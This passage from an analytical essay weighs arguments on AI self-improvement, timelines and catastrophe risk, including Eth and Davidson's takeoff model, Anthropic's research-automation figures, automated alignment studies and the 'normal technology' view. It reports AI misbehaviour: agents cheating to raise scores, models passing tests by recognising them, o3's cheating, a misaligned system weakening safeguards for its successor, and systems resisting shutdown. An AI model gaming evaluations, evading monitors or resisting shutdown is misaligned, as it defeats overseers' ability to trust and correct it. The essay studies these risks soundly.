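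Progress accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of work each improvement needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an example in which the number of chips never changes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how quickly the work gets harder:

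| Doubling | AI researchers | Time if each doubling needs 3 times as many papers as the last | Time if each needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 months (2 papers) | 2 months (2 papers) |
| Second | 2 | 3 months (6 papers) | 1.5 months (3 papers) |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 months (18 papers) | 1.1 months (4.5 papers) |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only the tripling is enough to slow progress down.

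Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research, the workforce has only doubled in the meantime, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Whenever r is above 1, the multiplier is below 1 and progress accelerates. In the table, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating case.

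Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about 81 days. No real system could do that, so r has to fall as software approaches the limits of what its hardware allows, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

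An r below 1 is only somewhat reassuring, because at 0.7 software still improves 32-fold in 300 days. Eth and Davidson think this is very roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today with the help of new hardware, but the improvement would start from systems that can already replace AI researchers.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human effort grows. Eth and Davidson mostly rely on estimates by the research group Epoch AI:

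| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari-style tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant, but its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise the range to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress came while computing power was growing, and their scenario holds it fixed. The final range includes both outcomes, and the adjustments are mostly judgement.

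Cunningham and colleagues give a comparable figure for language models. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this prediction rests on unsupported assumptions about growth and that its leading philosophical defences fail.

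This objection applies to Good's argument, which gives a reason to think that a better machine could design a still better one, but not that the improvements would be large. If each gain were half the size of the one before, a machine could improve itself forever and its total gain would never exceed twice the first gain.

Estimates of r are the best reply to Thorstad's objection, because they replace an assumption about growth with a measurement. They also show that the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas refutes the prediction only if it outpaces growth in the workforce, which it apparently hasn't in computer hardware. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. But these measurements come from people who had ever more computing power. Applying them to AI systems with a fixed amount requires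 another assumption about growth, so the objection still has some force.

### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

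Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computation experiments need. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. An AI with plenty of time to think could choose its experiments more carefully and catch bugs in them before running them.

Some past improvements may have been possible only because computing power kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that pre-training algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only at larger scales, freezing the number of chips would prevent much of this progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for missing computing power, but their results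 were inconclusive.

Uneven progress could also stall the loop. If training a model involves two processes that each cost $1 million, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million. Further work on the cheaper process then saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will be better at some parts of research than at others.

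Each cycle also takes time, because developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before an improvement leads to better research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this whole delay in its model. Training the largest models can take months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, so the delay may postpone an explosion without preventing it.

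### How much research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

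The rise is steep, but these are Anthropic's own figures, and AI systems rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI raters and the lack of any standard method.

A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude helps with most of the rest too, so the true figure may be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. In September OpenAI claimed, also based on its own assessment, that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

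There are few outside checks. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people judge such things poorly. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate a lot before AI automates all of it.

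Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself without more people or chips. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. If each extra point on the index raises research productivity by a fraction g, progress accelerates by itself when

r × g × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between training computation and the index, and implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, g has to be at least 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, the gain is 9% per point, below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they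 seem to be strengthening.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But the survey figure is very probably too high. If research is going at most twice as fast, as Anthropic says, g is about 4%, below both thresholds. These are averages, however, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

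In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

### Earlier AGI and a shorter warning

Partial automation is enough to shorten a timeline. Suppose AGI is 20 years of research away at today's pace. If AI doubles the pace after four years and again four years later, AGI arrives after ten years.

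The value of r matters most after AI has taken over the research completely. Whether it changes the date of AGI depends on whether that happens before AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might get very good at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, while remaining weak at messier work. The loop could then run for some time before AGI and bring it much closer, provided the gains carried over to other kinds of work. But if automating research requires an AI that can do nearly everything else too, a high r affects only the speed of takeoff, and a person could expect an explosion after AGI and still have a long timeline.

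Automation also raises conditional risk, mainly by speeding up events after AGI. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months and guess that it might double every month or two after full automation. If the first really alarming accident came five doublings before AI could take over, people would have two and a half years to respond at today's pace, but only five months at one doubling a month. Rules that apply only to systems trained with a lot of computing power might not help, because software could improve dangerously on the same chips.

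The faster pace would also widen the gap between competitors. Software efficiency now doubles every six months, so a company six months behind the leader is one doubling behind. If efficiency doubled every month, the same company would be six doublings behind, a factor of 64. One developer, or the government that controlled it, might then have capabilities that nobody else could match.

People would also depend on AI systems to supervise other AI systems. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Automated review is a sensible way to handle this volume, but it works only if the monitors are reliable. A misaligned system that helped to train its successor could pass on its goals or weaken the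 safeguards.

Whereas Ines's belief about simplicity is about what intelligence is like, the expectation that AI will automate AI research is a prediction about a process, and much of the danger in that process comes from losing time to prepare. If we assume that AGI arrives in 2040 whether or not AI automates research, automation no longer takes away years before AGI, but it still takes away months afterwards. The expectation therefore still raises conditional risk and counts as a shared driver. But it is easy to count the lost years twice. If Omar raises his risk estimate because he expects AGI in 2030, he shouldn't raise it again because automation leaves fewer years to prepare.

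An early date could also strengthen the loop. Eth and Davidson argue that r is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes soon, because software will still be further from its limits. If they are right, early arrival would partly cause fast takeoff, whereas Kokotajlo treats it mainly as a sign that AGI was easy to build.

People can also influence how much AI speeds up AI research, whereas no policy can change whether intelligence is simple. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit not to let AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, such as five times its recent pace, without specific precautions. If such a limit held, it would both lengthen timelines and reduce risk.

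### Automating alignment research

The same automation could also speed up safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has more promising ideas than people to work on them. In their experiment, AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores to choose its next attempt. A run lasted up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that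 copied answers from a stronger model or used test data, and each problem had a set of tests that the agents never saw.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On all seven problems the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

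The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from their results, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues describe the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

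The side effects may also be larger than the headline suggests. All ten chosen methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed the check on general ability because it had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

A second experiment came closer to what developers would need during an intelligence explosion. Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch index.

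The agents succeeded on problems that researchers already know how to measure. Nobody has a test for a failure that hasn't appeared yet, and a model that hides its goals might pass every existing test. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

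Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent can try hundreds of fixes for a fault that shows up in half an hour, but not for one that appears only after days of independent work. Automation could therefore make AI safer every month while safety falls further behind capability. Safety research also gets a small share of resources. Anthropic estimates that in one week of July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computing power for its AI research, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. It calls these estimates conservative, and some safety work needs few chips. But anyone who expects automated alignment research to cancel out the danger needs a reason to think that research using 12% of the computing power will keep up with research using the other 88%.

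## The view of AI as normal technology, and doubts about deep learning

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without a scientific breakthrough. They have probably made the best-known case for holding a long timeline along with little fear of catastrophe. They would have to rethink much of what they believe about AI if AI research started to run by itself.

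Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on deep learning stalling, though readers often group them with Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, who doubt that today's deep learning can reach general intelligence. Someone who thinks deep learning will stall has a reason to expect AGI later, but still needs a separate reason to expect it to be safe.

### Why the effects could be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so their use of "normal" includes technologies with major effects. They separate methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method, a program that uses one to draft contracts is an application, and a law firm that reorganises its work around the program has adopted it. Methods can improve quickly while applications and adoption lag.

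AI applications take longer to develop when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each step had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in many industries. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, separately in each place.

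Adoption can take even longer. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

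Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool from the health software company Epic shows why institutions are cautious. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and although it predicted sepsis well in the company's own tests, it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

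The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, and "use" evidently covers anything from one question to a daily habit.

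The AI Futures Project also doubts that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars reveal a real limit on how fast AI can progress. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the delay may only show how much data current AI needs. This seems right about learning to drive, but it doesn't explain how a hospital would rewrite its procedures any faster.

The more serious objection is about who has to adopt AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the users that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their evidence about hospitals and factories is good evidence about the economy, but much weaker evidence about a few organisations that badly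 want the newest systems and face few rules on using them internally.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow effects doesn't depend on AI's abilities levelling off. When some people warmed to the normal-technology view after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had misunderstood it. An impressive new model shouldn't count against the view either. Someone can therefore expect very capable AI soon and still agree that its economic effects will be slow.

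### Why people could stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for safety is mostly about how people use AI. Auditors can test a system before release, monitors can watch for odd behaviour, and automatic cut-offs can stop it when it crosses a threshold. Engineers can give it access only to what a task requires and make its actions reversible where possible. These controls avoid the need for a person to approve every action, which would waste most of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of oversight, much as factory workers now spend their time looking after machines.

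"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the market will help keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper acknowledges that the market did less to make social media safe. People can usually trace a car crash to the car, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to society, so companies had less reason to fix them.

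"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through more research. Similarly, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, then ruled out an impact after taking more measurements. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of measuring now will settle whether it happens.

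The distinction is useful for deciding what to research, but it doesn't make a risk small. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the assumptions behind a takeover are true, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they are. That comes to 6%, which is the estimate they have to use until the research is done. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers because nobody has a precise model or a useful set of past cases to base them on. If they are right, we should distrust a very low number as much as a high one.

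Narayanan and Kapoor discount misalignment mainly because organisations don't give important work to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before it ran anything important. This argument works for an AI that fails openly, but an AI that behaved well because it recognised the test would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this possibility as an engineering problem, in which people have the advantage of being able to look inside the system. The size of that advantage depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find there.

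### Attackers don't wait for adoption

The argument from slow adoption barely applies to deliberate misuse, because a criminal can start using AI immediately even if a hospital may need ten years to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), explaining that their view of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

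Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity. Automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools to repair their software, and had better access to it than attackers did. But the early internet also had a period when a 15-year-old could take down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

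"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means reducing the damage a shock can do, wherever it comes from. For cyberattacks, this includes paying people to report flaws and helping small organisations test their own systems. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. The paper contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Freely available models are only months behind the best, so the paper argues that nonproliferation would delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most unless governments become very intrusive.

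Some resilience measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like, but others would help only in some cases. For example, wide access to powerful models gives more defenders good tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. How likely people think superintelligence is therefore affects which policies they consider safe.

### Which premises do which job

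Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The main premises divide roughly like this:

| Premise | Slower effects? | Lower risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations need years to change how they work | Yes | Only for harms that depend on wide adoption |
| AI must learn many jobs through costly real-world experience | Yes | Somewhat, since failures appear gradually |
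| Audits, monitoring and limited access work even on misaligned AI | No | Yes |
| Defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers | No | Yes |
| Systems must prove themselves before they get important work | Yes | Yes |
| AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI | Yes | Yes |

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that surprise even the developers. His example shows that someone can expect AI's effects to be slow without thinking its risks are low.

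The last two premises in the table affect both timelines and catastrophe estimates, as Ines's belief about simplicity does, but in the opposite direction. If organisations insist on proof of reliability, AI spreads slowly, and people catch dangerous faults before much depends on the system. But not everyone insists on such proof. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The AI Futures Project notes that its owners briefly took it down, and that millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

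The premise that AI won't far surpass people who use AI rests on the distinction between intelligence and power. The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction confuses matters and answers with a joke paper on whether a machine could ever be larger than a human. Like "intelligence", "larger" is ambiguous in some cases, such as when comparing a person with a long thin snake, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Vagueness near the human level therefore doesn't rule out an AI far above it. Narayanan and Kapoor need a further argument to do that, though the joke doesn't show that such an AI is possible.

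### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement came out of a workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

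The statement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learns and copes with new situations at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists;
- strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029;
- AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029;
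- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from autonomous control of critical systems;
- a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

They disagree about what comes next. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027* that April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They don't think a company can finish strong AGI in a laboratory, because building it would take long experience in the real world. They also think control methods will keep working, whereas *AI 2027* expects those methods to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

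Both sides also agree that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next ten years, the world would not be normal at all. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this would mean their framework had failed. Learning that strong AGI was coming in 2033 should therefore worry them far more than the loss of preparation time alone would justify. They would be in the same position as Nadia when she learned only the date. They have more or less said this themselves, writing that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

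So their low estimate of risk depends partly on AGI taking a long time to arrive. To compare it with Kokotajlo's, we would need to know how dangerous they think AGI would be if it arrived in 2033, and they haven't given a number.

### LeCun and a different kind of machine

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks language models lack lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He doubts language models, not deep learning itself, and he left Meta to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

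In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun compared the data available to a language model and to a child. A large model had trained on about 10¹³ units of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times as much. He concluded that text alone can't be enough. But neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so much of the visual data is redundant, and children who are born blind still become intelligent adults.

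He has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then

P(a correct answer of n words) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per word, a 100-word answer stays correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-word answer almost never does. This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from an error, which is its weak point. Models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, so long answers can be more accurate than short ones.

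Despite his doubts, LeCun doesn't have an especially long timeline. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and that this wasn't far from what Sam Altman was saying. He mainly disagreed with Altman about how people would get there.

His low estimate of risk comes from a separate argument about design. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes an AI that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest cost. Designers would fix part of the cost function permanently, so they could build in guardrails that training can't remove. He also thinks intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate.

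A guardrail against hurting people, though, works only if the AI's model of the world correctly represents what hurting people involves. A planner optimising its objectives might find a harmful action that the model wrongly classes as harmless. This is the same problem as the faulty timer. Byrnes made a detailed version of this objection in a 2023 essay arguing that LeCun's proposal has an unsolved alignment problem.

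Byrnes shares LeCun's doubts about language models. LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid, but Byrnes thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. So those doubts alone can't explain LeCun's optimism. They could even be a reason to expect more danger, if Forethought is right that today's methods are unusually safe.

### Marcus and Mitchell

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls for systems that combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI, have a lot of built-in knowledge, reason reliably, and keep track of what is happening in the world. He expects AI without these features to keep making foolish mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

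He still worries about AI. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and he told the US Senate that AI needed regulation. In an essay that year, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that AI can be dangerous without being very intelligent if many people rely on it or criminals can use it. AI's unreliability is both his reason for thinking AGI is far off and one of his reasons for worry. This kind of danger doesn't depend on AGI, so a later AGI date does little to reduce it.

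Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, focuses on abstraction, analogy and common sense. For example, a person who learns what "on top of" means for blocks can apply it to a hat, a mountain or a social hierarchy. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she warns against treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, and repeats an old comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon.

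Unlike Marcus's doubts, hers do lower her estimate of risk. In a 2019 essay for the *New York Times*, she criticised the idea of a superintelligent machine that causes a disaster by pursuing a badly stated goal because it lacks the common sense to know what people meant. She doesn't think general intelligence can exist without that kind of understanding. This gives her reason to think both that AGI is hard to build and that a disastrous misunderstanding is unlikely once someone builds it. Even if she assumed AGI would arrive in 2040, she would have a reason to expect less danger.

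The usual reply is that an AI might understand what people want and still not care, as o3's cheating suggests. Mitchell's argument is stronger against worries about literal-minded machines than against worries about machines with their own goals.

### Test scores and adoption figures

The ARC-AGI tests, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, come close to measuring what Mitchell says is missing. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, a system sees a few coloured grids and must infer the rule that changes one into another, then apply it to a new grid. The best public systems scored below 10% at launch. Eleven months later, Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

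ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to find the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026, and that Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

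A sceptic could cite the gap between Astra's two scores, which suggests that the model alone is poor at deciding what to remember. But if better software around the model can make up for this, the missing memory may be an engineering problem rather than a reason to expect a long wait. Either way, the score rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months. Anyone who had expected this test to stay difficult for years should shorten their timeline at least a little.

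A system can score well and still reach its answers differently from people. In 2025 Mitchell and her colleagues tested reasoning models on simpler ARC-type puzzles and asked them to state the rules they had used. When the best models received the grids as text, they matched people's accuracy but relied more often than people on superficial patterns instead of the intended idea. This somewhat supports her doubts, though the models she tested are now old.

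Adoption by firms has been much slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, it would take nearly ten more years to reach 80%, though new technologies often spread faster midway through adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

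Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this combination of fast-rising scores and modest effects. It isn't much evidence against *AI 2027*, because its authors also expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and they signed a statement that AI might beat these tests by 2027 or 2028. The results are stronger evidence against the view that current methods couldn't produce such scores.

### What the sceptics say now

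In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote from July 2026, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. The following month, he and Kapoor wrote in the title of an essay that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

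In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a contributor recalls Narayanan saying he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That commitment is more useful than those most forecasters make, although people could argue about whether a particular assistant qualifies.

LeCun still holds that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as he told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He predicted in January 2025 that within three to five years nobody sensible would use them as the central part of an AI system, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

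Marcus disputed in the same month that Astra is AGI. In 2022 he had listed five things he didn't expect AI to do by 2029, and said that managing three of them would be a sign of AGI:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is happening;
- do the same for a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description;
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

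AI systems now produce many computer-checked proofs, so the last looks the most vulnerable. The kitchen looks the safest.

None of the five sceptics seems to have publicly raised a catastrophe estimate because AGI looked closer. Marcus raised his in 2025, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, but his reason was what he saw as recklessness by Elon Musk and his AI company xAI.

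## Reasoning from first principles or from past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor start with how long factories took to adopt electricity, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors start with how AI research works and ask what happens once AI can do it. So they disagree partly about method. Reasoning from first principles means building a model of how something works and working out what follows from it. Reasoning from past cases means finding a set of similar cases, called a reference class, and forecasting from how often the event happened in them.

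### One announcement, two forecasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company announces it will build AGI within ten years. One forecaster reasons from first principles. She thinks AGI needs 1,000 times more computation than the largest training run so far, sees that training runs grow about fourfold a year, and gives the company a 70% chance of success. She also thinks that training rewards good results whatever the system's motives, and that a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. She therefore estimates a 30% chance of catastrophe if the company succeeds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 21% chance of catastrophe from this project.

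Her colleague counts past cases instead. He finds 40 earlier announcements that a revolutionary technology was ten years away, six of which came true on time. He also finds 50 technologies that people feared would end humanity, none of which did. A forecast of zero would be overconfident, so he uses Laplace's rule of succession:

P(it happens next time) = (times it has happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

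This gives 7/42, or about 17%, for AGI within ten years, and 1/52, or about 2%, for catastrophe if AGI arrives. His overall estimate is 0.3%, about 1/65 of hers.

Each method produced both a timeline and a conditional risk, so a person's choice of method could influence both. But the colleague's low numbers depend heavily on which cases he chose to count.

### Which past cases to count

AGI belongs to many reference classes, and they give very different forecasts:

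| Reference class | Timeline | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | Long, since adoption often took decades | Very low, since none has wiped out humanity |
| Arrivals of a more intelligent species | No forecast | High, since many large mammals died out after people arrived |
| Predictions of doom | No forecast | Very low, since humanity has survived them all |
| Earlier forecasts of AI progress | Shorter than forecasters think, if they have usually been too slow | No forecast |

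Only the first class supports both a longer timeline and a lower conditional risk. A person who reasons from the history of species may be very worried about AI catastrophe but have no opinion about timelines.

A forecaster can't choose a reference class just by counting past cases. To argue that AGI resembles a new technology more than a new species, the forecaster has to explain what it will be able to do and whether it will have goals of its own. That is an argument from first principles, so the two methods are harder to separate than they appear.

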